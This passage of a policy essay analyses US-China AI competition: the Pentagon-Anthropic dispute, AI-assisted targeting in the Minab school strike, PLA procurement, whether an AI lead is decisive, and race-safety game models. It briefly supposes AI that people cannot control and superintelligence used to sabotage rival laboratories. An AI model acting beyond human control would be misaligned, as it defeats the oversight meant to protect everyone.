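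On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use a law that compels companies to provide what national defence requires. The California judge later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March.

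The courts have split. The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second label, which rests on a different and broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the majority's reasoning that the law covers a supplier that can change how its product works, even if its motives are good. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

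The Pentagon and its supplier both accepted that a commercial model could serve the armed forces, but they fought over who decides how the military may use it. The Pentagon has a serious argument, because a commander planning an operation would not want it to depend on a company's terms of service. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

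But Anthropic had very little control to give up. Its limits existed only in the contract, and it could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude. The appeals court answered that Anthropic could still shape later versions through training, which is true of every other AI supplier too. The dissenting judge warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the label.

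A limit of this kind therefore depends on the customer being honest and having no other supplier. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and by September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to their models, its research chief said in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven combines data from many sources. Claude had been part of it, and the Pentagon had allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have since taken Claude's place.

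On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the school was on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and that its site had once belonged to their base. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data.

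The Pentagon has not published its findings. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, members of Congress said the investigating officer submitted a first draft in April and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had held it since. The military has not officially accepted responsibility. A UN mission concluded that the United States had committed war crimes, although Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued this more convincingly.

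People also disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed humans, not AI (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Officials involved in the unpublished review told Bloomberg that old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).

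These accounts can all be true. Maven could have recommended the building because of an outdated record, and a person could have approved it without checking. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that found the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school. If so, someone had the right information, but it didn't reach the software or the person who approved the strike.

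Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help, since software can quickly compare a target list with public maps. But Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early AI targeting reduced civilian harm in Somalia. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then.

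### What China's army is buying

Chinese strategists expect war to become "intelligentised", with AI used throughout reconnaissance, command and weapons, much as computer networks are now. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Beijing also promotes military-civil fusion, a policy of moving technology and expertise between the civilian economy and the armed forces.

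The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchases, so outsiders can see part of what this means in practice. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. There were 1,560 suppliers, according to the defence news site Army Recognition, and CSET looked closely at the 338 that had won more than one contract.

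The PLA's largest suppliers were mostly the state-owned arms companies and research institutes that have always equipped it. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were firms that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010. CSET found that the firms reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutes. That is only about three contracts each, so the PLA seems to be trying out many small suppliers. The Chinese company JOUAV sells drones and AI software that combines data from heat sensors. Defense One (2025) points out that a fishing crew could use them to find other ships at night, well beyond the horizon.

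A second study, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 unclassified PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, according to Rescana's *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List*. The study describes requests for systems that recognise people by their face or walk, recover deleted data, and make or detect deepfakes. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The researchers also found the PLA testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence, tracking ships and finding targets on land, at sea and in space, as The Decoder reports. Contractors have also installed DeepSeek's open-weight models for the PLA, and an American hospital can download the same models.

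These studies rely on unclassified notices, which leave out secret programmes. A request shows what the PLA wants, not what it has, and a firm that reports no state ownership may still answer to the state. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 records from 2020, but it used a different sample, so comparing the totals would not measure growth.

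American officials often cite China's military-civil fusion as a reason to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, yet Hegseth's strategy also depends on moving technology from business to the armed forces. The clearest difference is that American companies can resist more easily. Anthropic publicly refused the US government's terms, sued, and won in one of two courts, which a Chinese laboratory would find much harder to do against the PLA.

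### Is peaceful competition an illusion?

Some people conclude that peaceful AI competition is an illusion because every advance is also a military one. Hegseth's 30-day rule is good evidence for this view. If the Pentagon keeps to it, a better American product becomes a better American military tool within about a month, and officials in Beijing have to plan for that. The rule also gives less reason to hope that civilian AI would shift the balance of power only slowly.

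However, having a model does not by itself enable armed forces to fight with it. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents or connect GenAI.mil to their email. Armed forces also need things that a software update cannot provide: missiles, trained people and accurate records, the last of which was missing in Minab.

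Cyberattack is the main exception, because there the software is the weapon. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos while the model was still closed to the public, despite the ban on Anthropic's products. The claim that every advance in AI is a military advance is nearly true of models that find flaws in code, but much less true of AI that reads X-rays.

Spending also suggests that war is not the main reason for developing AI. The four contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total, while Hegseth wrote of "hundreds of billions" in private investment. Even if that meant only $200 billion, the contracts would be at most 0.4% of it. The Pentagon spends more on AI than this, but the companies would clearly build their models even if no army bought them. Competition over AI will make both armed forces stronger, as competition over steel, lorries and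 computers did, but governments did not have to treat all of those as weapons.

### Limits on uses

Others conclude instead that governments should limit particular uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons or attacking without a human decision, rather than the technology itself. Experience with older dual-use technologies gives this idea some support.

Civil nuclear power is the hardest case for keeping commercial and military technology apart. Enriching uranium for a reactor takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Governments nevertheless allow enrichment and have inspectors measure the material to try to detect whether about 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, roughly enough for a bomb, has gone missing. These safeguards have gaps. India, which never joined the treaty behind them, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied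 for peaceful purposes. The safeguards also restrain only countries that have given up nuclear weapons, which the United States and China have not.

The Chicago Convention of 1944 classifies aircraft by use, not design, so any aircraft in military, customs or police service counts as a state aircraft. Boeing's 737 carries passengers for Chinese airlines, and the US Navy hunts submarines with a version of it. Registration, markings and flight plans help other countries tell civil aircraft from military ones, though not always. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Moscow said it had taken it for a spy plane.

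The same kind of rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead. The rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was a modified Soviet missile. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not restrict rockets. In the 1990s, American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets. After two of the companies helped investigate a failed launch, officials in Washington feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles. Congress tightened the export rules, and the business soon ended.

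An AI model leaves few outward signs of how it is being used, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium and radar operators can follow an airliner. If Anthropic could not see how its own customer used Claude, Beijing has even less chance of doing so. Hatz notes that scholars who doubt the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons point to this difficulty of detection and to the large role of private companies. Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and some proposals would control them in a similar way, but counting chips shows how much AI a country can run and reveals little about its purpose.

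The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has lasted with very little inspection, probably because neither superpower badly wanted to put them there. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons looks similar, since both governments already say that humans should keep that decision. Autonomous attacks are much harder to ban. The Pentagon drove out a supplier partly over such a limit, and the PLA is experimenting with drone swarms and autonomous decision-making.

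A rule requiring a human to approve every attack could also achieve very little. If Petraeus is right, the strike on Minab would have satisfied it. A better rule would cover how much time and information that person has, but outsiders would find that even harder to check.

Limits on particular uses of AI do have one important advantage over a cap on AI itself, which is that they would not freeze the American lead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. A cap on AI could look to Beijing like another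 Baruch Plan.

### An arms race inside a wider competition

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree competition over AI as a whole does not fit this description, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, such as translation. But scholars also accept that a wider technology race can contain an arms race in military AI.

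Official documents support the second point. In his strategy, Hegseth refers to "the AI arms race", tells the armed forces to treat military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future", and accepts the risks of imperfect AI in order to move faster. The PLA's requests cover many of the same uses. It is less clear that each side is reacting to the other. The unclassified strategy does not mention China, and any army would want better targeting whatever its rival was doing.

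Calling AI competition an arms race can affect policy. Pascal and Hwang argued that if the United States sees AI this way, it will be much slower to share data and software for purposes such as disaster relief and preventing pandemics. Some scholars therefore prefer other comparisons. Hatz describes work by Barnhart, who compares AI with the space race and emphasises prestige. The United States spent heavily to reach the Moon first, although the Moon was of little military use. A country can likewise race for AI without mainly wanting weapons, but its rival may not be able to tell whether weapons are the main aim.

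## Is there a race that one country can win?

The United States won the race to the Moon in 1969 by landing there first, and that win was permanent. With most technologies, a country that comes first can still be overtaken. The German engineer Karl Benz built the first practical petrol car in the 1880s, but by the 1920s American companies made most of the world's cars. People who want the United States to win at AI think being first will matter much more this time, because the winner could gain power over every other country.

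### The case for an American victory

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that companies would soon build AI that can do AI research. A company could then run vast numbers of these AI researchers day and night, which would speed up progress so much that a lead of a few months would become a huge gap in ability. The leader could turn that gap into a decisive strategic advantage. He believed some country would end up with this power, and he wanted it to be a democracy.

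*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and lists the weapons its supporters expect, including cyberattacks that leave a country unable to retaliate, swarms of coordinated drones, and missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better sensors and guided weapons routed Iraq's huge army in a hundred-hour ground war.

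He did not want the United States to use this power for conquest. Once its victory was certain, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept limits on superintelligence. This plan faces the commitment problem, because China would have to trust a country that could break its word with almost no consequences.

Similar ideas had already reached the Biden administration. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials became worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Many people in policy circles came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would make whoever built it first dominant. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting there first, and they chose chips as the way to do it. Rendall and colleagues recount that in November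 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The White House published its own plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes it as a call to remove barriers to innovation. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, exports to allies and wider use of AI by American businesses. A victory of this kind would look more like leading a market than overpowering China. Trump's remarks in September 2026 fit either meaning. He said that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so".

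In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that American and other democratic companies needed better models than China's "if we want to prevail", and that a temporary lead might become a durable one. He still defends export controls. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. These views are consistent if he thinks the United States can give up some of its lead to be more careful, which it could not do if the lead were only a few weeks.

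The case for trying to win doesn't require certainty that winning is possible. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that AI will greatly speed up its own development, a 50% chance that a small lead would then become an overwhelming one, and a 50% chance that the leader would then keep it long enough to use it. The chance of all three is one in eight. Few governments would ignore a one-in-eight chance that a rival could overpower them.

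However, a danger can be serious without justifying a race. If racing raises the chance that the United States gets there first from 80% to 90%, it changes who wins in only 1.25% of cases (one-eighth of 10%). A race that also added two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophic war would do more harm than good, unless Chinese dominance would be much worse than the war. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance of being true, and thinks racing would raise the American chance from 40% to 80%, would get about 14% instead of 1.25%. Much of the disagreement about racing comes from different guesses at these numbers.

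### What a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a country with a lead of *L* months has AI that is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival's.

| Lead | Capability doubles every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
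| 9 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |

If AI capability doubles every six months, a country six months ahead has AI twice as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead makes its AI eight times as capable. This is the best argument that a modest lead could suddenly matter a great deal.

The table assumes that the follower always stays the same number of months behind. It could fall further behind if AI speeds up only the leader's research. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and both countries' AI capabilities double every six months. If the leader's capabilities then start doubling every two months while the follower's still double every six, the leader's AI will be 32 times as capable as the follower's after a year.

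The follower could also catch up faster, because better AI tools make copying easier. The follower's delay might shrink from six months to two, just as the doubling time does, and the leader's AI would then still be only twice as capable. Faster progress therefore favours the leader only if research speeds up more than copying does.

An eightfold advantage in AI would also give a country less than an eightfold advantage in war, because armies need ships, fuel and trained people too. Economists who model contests often assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. Under that assumption, a side eight times as strong would win 89% of the time. If strength grew only with the cube root of AI capability, a side with eight times the capability would be twice as strong and have a 67% chance of winning, which is far from a decisive strategic advantage.

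Aschenbrenner's own comparison with the Gulf War suggests how long a lead would have to be. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade, ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a country would need to lead by two or three years to have a comparable advantage. A six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. That is a considerable military advantage, but armies have fought well with equipment five years older than the enemy's.

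### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Many researchers outside the laboratories also expect AI to speed up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Until recently, though, there was little evidence on whether AI was already speeding up AI research.

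The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications.

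Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. When METR included models from all developers, scores were rising 1.4 times as fast as before.

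If capability used to double every six months and the pace has risen 1.9 times, it now doubles about every three months. A six-month lead would then make the leader's AI 3.7 times as capable as the follower's, or 2.6 times as capable if the figure for all developers is used. The eightfold advantage requires a threefold speed-up, which METR said it would not find surprising. So far, however, METR's estimates are closer to the slow end of the table.

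Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a much more dramatic conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasons that better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if overall progress has doubled without extra computing power, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that labour and computing power matter equally, so that the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Anthropic would then need four to nine times as much research labour to find methods two to three times as fast.

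She settles on about ten times because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar gain, twelvefold, from their internal models. She thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if better models keep adding research labour.

Her model also gives a reason for doubt. With no extra computing power for experiments, doubling the speed of discovery again would take four times as much labour, and doubling it once more would take sixteen times. AI can supply a lot of labour, but it needs computing power to run. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this finding.

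In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

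The situation may have changed in a few weeks, and a company chief has reason to make progress sound exciting. Google could also have sped up its releases more than its progress. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google released four models in seven weeks, and the fourth beat another model by only one point. If AI mostly debugs and prepares releases, a laboratory can release models more often without discovering better methods any faster.

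Google reported no significant acceleration, but it has kept up with Anthropic. In November its new model came third on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and scored 59 on the coding index, where Anthropic's best scored 58. A few years earlier, Anthropic had predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That could still happen, but these three American companies are currently close together.

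Public models may hide a growing gap, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress has hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. This is a problem for governments, which find the most important lead the hardest to see. Even METR, with months of access, disagreed with Anthropic about how to describe the company's progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

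### How far behind is China?

Most estimates of China's position compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, because China's leading companies publish many of their models and the top American companies mostly don't. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the leading open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

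The estimates vary a great deal:

- Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag at three months on its index of general capability. 
- *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. 
- Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* compares the two countries directly and says the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three.
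- Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

The private tests are probably the better guide. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Even so, a model can fall behind on difficult research and still be good enough for most businesses.

The lag has shrunk since the early days of chatbots. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, judged that open models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, about 16 months after its release. DeepSeek's V3 then matched GPT-4o in about seven months. This counts against the idea that American companies were already pulling permanently ahead. But the lag shrank before the acceleration METR describes, and OpenAI already had a more advanced model than GPT-4o when DeepSeek matched it.

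These estimates are far enough apart to support opposite policies. With a lag of three months and capability doubling every six months, the best American AI is 1.4 times as capable as the best Chinese AI. With a lag of nine months and capability doubling every three months, it is eight times as capable. Unreleased models in either country would shift the gap in that country's favour.

The American advantage in computing power is clearer. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies controlled about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. If capability grows in proportion to computing power, this sevenfold advantage equals a lead of 17 months when capability doubles every six months, but less than six months when it doubles every two months. Even a large advantage in chips would therefore give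 the United States only a short lead if methods were improving very quickly, unless the chips also helped it find better methods first.

### How a lead leaks away

A follower can copy a leader by reading published research, hiring people who know the methods, training its own model on the answers of a better one, or stealing the trained parameters. Werner argued in 2024 that private companies could not fully protect their models from theft, even with government help. He thought protecting them might require the security used for top-secret government work, and that even this might not stop every theft.

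Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously. It told METR that it had removed information from the report because that information could speed up other developers. If a few facts about how Anthropic works would help its rivals, then part of its lead is knowledge that one employee could memorise and pass on.

Asia Society points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, after spies in the Manhattan Project passed on the design. The monopoly also didn't give the United States control over Soviet behaviour. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

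People who believe in decisive strategic advantage have a good answer to this. The United States had very few bombs in the 1940s and no easy way to sabotage the Soviet programme. A country with superintelligence might break into its rival's laboratories and stop them from catching up, so a lead of a few months could be enough. Stolen model parameters would also be less useful than a stolen bomb design, because China would need chips to run the model, and with one-seventh of the American computing power it could run about one-seventh as many copies.

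This answer also gives the leader a reason to sabotage its rival quickly, and the rival a reason to act first.

### More than one contest

Kahl thinks the United States and China are competing in several contests at once: building the most capable models, controlling computing power, spreading their technology to other countries, and putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one contest doesn't guarantee a lead in another. The United States might sell the most advanced services while China supplies cheaper models to much of the world and uses AI better in manufacturing. Kahl expects two AI powers with different strengths rather than an outright winner.

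In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and the RAND researcher Jim Mitre had earlier counted at least five races, including races to put AI into national security organisations and into the economy. Kahl doubts that one invention would settle everything, but he does not think that competition is pointless or that America's lead is worthless.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from technologies like electricity and computers mainly by spreading them through the whole economy, and that inventing them first matters less. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding credits its many ordinary engineers, who could put new machinery to use in one industry after another. Japan later led in consumer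 electronics and memory chips, yet the United States got more out of computers.

If Ding is right, a government that wants to win should train people to use AI and help small firms adopt it. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, gives similar advice in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute. He wants the United States to build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and work out how companies and workers can use AI. Otherwise, he warns, China might do better once computing power is no longer the main constraint. Most of these measures are forms of healthy competition.

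The weakness in Ding's argument is that his examples took decades. Electricity took so long to spread partly because people had to learn how to redesign factories around it. If AI could do the redesigning, much of that delay might disappear. Slow adoption of AI in China's textile mills also would not reassure someone who fears an overwhelming cyberattack next year.

Ding and Aschenbrenner could both be right about different kinds of AI. While AI remains a tool that people have to learn to use, Ding's history is the better guide, and the small share of firms using AI intensively in 2024 supports his view. If AI begins to do nearly all the work of invention and adoption, the country that builds the best models could win the other contests too. METR's findings make that seem more likely than it did a year ago, but they concern one company's progress on clearly specified tasks.

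### Would it matter that the winner was a democracy?

The moral argument for winning has force. A government with elections, independent courts and a free press seems less likely to abuse overwhelming power than one without them. A dictatorship with superintelligent surveillance might never fall. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in 2024 that if China led in AI, it would use the technology to spy on its own citizens and create new cyberweapons. Amodei hoped democracies could turn an AI lead into an "eternal 1991", extending the dominance they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

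But a few companies build the models, and a small group of executives or officials, rather than voters, might control the most capable one. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won an AI race might not remain stable at home. If AI could overpower a foreign army, whoever controlled it might also be able to ignore a court order. The argument for a democratic winner therefore depends on the country remaining a democracy after it wins.

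The argument is also weaker if the United States might lose the race, or if people might lose control of AI built too quickly. Someone can want American models to stay ahead of Chinese ones, as insurance against a hostile China, without seeking the power to overwhelm it.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence began without good evidence that China was taking part. He warned that the story could become self-fulfilling. However, Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it "plausible" that AI will reach a point where the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely.

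China's main AI policies support his claim about Beijing's priorities. In August 2025, the government published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its main targets are more than 70% use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It sets no date for building AGI. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for carrying out AI Plus in full and for China to lead in the industrial use of AI. China is competing seriously, but in a way that seems much closer to the contest Ding describes than to Aschenbrenner's.

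Chinese laboratories, like American ones, are trying to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. They also count Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal too.

A company can want to build AGI without believing that the first country to build it will rule the world. A company that did believe this would have a strong reason to keep its best work secret, but DeepSeek and Moonshot publish models that American rivals can study. Their openness is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that is behind loses little by publishing and can take customers from the leader. It would be stronger evidence if they kept publishing after moving ahead. If they stopped releasing their best models,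 or if Beijing gathered the country's scarce chips into one national project, there would be a much stronger case that China was racing for dominance.

Beijing could also be hiding such a project already. It would not appear in the published plans, and the Manhattan Project stayed secret from most Americans until 1945. But a project on that scale would need a large share of China's AI chips, and Chinese companies have only about a tenth of the world's computing power.

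Werner described in 2024 how American talk of an AI race might change Chinese leaders' minds. If they came to believe that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, they would have reason either to catch up whatever the consequences or to stop everyone's progress, perhaps by attacking Taiwan's chip factories. Since then, an American commission has called for a Manhattan Project, the White House has published a plan to win the race, and the president has said that the winner takes all. The public evidence that the United States is racing is now stronger than the public evidence that China is.

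## Does racing make AI less safe?

A hurried AI project could cause a catastrophe even if the United States and China never fought. A company that cut testing short might release a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. It might also build AI that people cannot control, the third danger Rendall and colleagues see in a race. Advocates of healthy competition argue that developers will take fewer precautions if they believe their country's survival depends on being first. People who want the United States to win answer that a comfortable lead gives it time to be careful.

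### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model in which both sides are partly right. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

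A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the United States leads China by Δ, both know this, and the United States chooses safety s. China can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it can expect about s − Δ from overtaking. If it lets the United States win, it can expect s(1 − e). China therefore holds back if

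s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

If the United States chose a safety level above Δ/e, China would lower its own safety to overtake it, the United States would do the same to regain the lead, and both would continue until China preferred to let the United States win. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the highest level the leader can maintain is 1 or Δ/e, whichever is smaller.

A lead of 0.2 means that the United States can be 0.2 safer than China and still finish level. If enmity is 0.5, the United States can afford a safety level of only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.2, it can take full precautions. The chance of disaster for other combinations is:

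| Enmity | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, as advocates of healthy competition would hope. A larger lead also makes it safer, so people who want the United States to pull further ahead can use the same formula. Safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity. If the United States held China back and doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but enmity also doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, its safety would stay at 0.5. Whether a larger lead would improve safety therefore depends on how much enmity the effort to gain it would create.

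The model rests on strong assumptions, so its percentages are not forecasts. In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and all the teams agree on how dangerous each shortcut is. The leader uses its whole lead for precautions, whereas a real government that doubted the danger might use it for something else. Every precaution in the model slows a team down, but some real precautions pay for themselves because businesses would rather buy a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data.

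### Should rivals know how close they are?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and random capabilities between 0 and 0.5 face a 50% chance of disaster if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because teams that turn out to be close in capability have a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

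Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. If the leading firm goes above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each may be willing to hold back as long as the other does. But if a firm can keep its progress secret for a while, it can build a lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to stop holding back.

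The two results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, as real laboratories can. The newer model is therefore the better guide on this point. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Openness probably helps most when two countries have already agreed to hold back and want to check on each other. Without such an agreement, it may mainly show a government that its rival is catching up.

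### Three games

People who think a race is inevitable usually think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, while optimists prefer to describe it as a stag hunt. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the same race can be either, depending on how dangerous it is.

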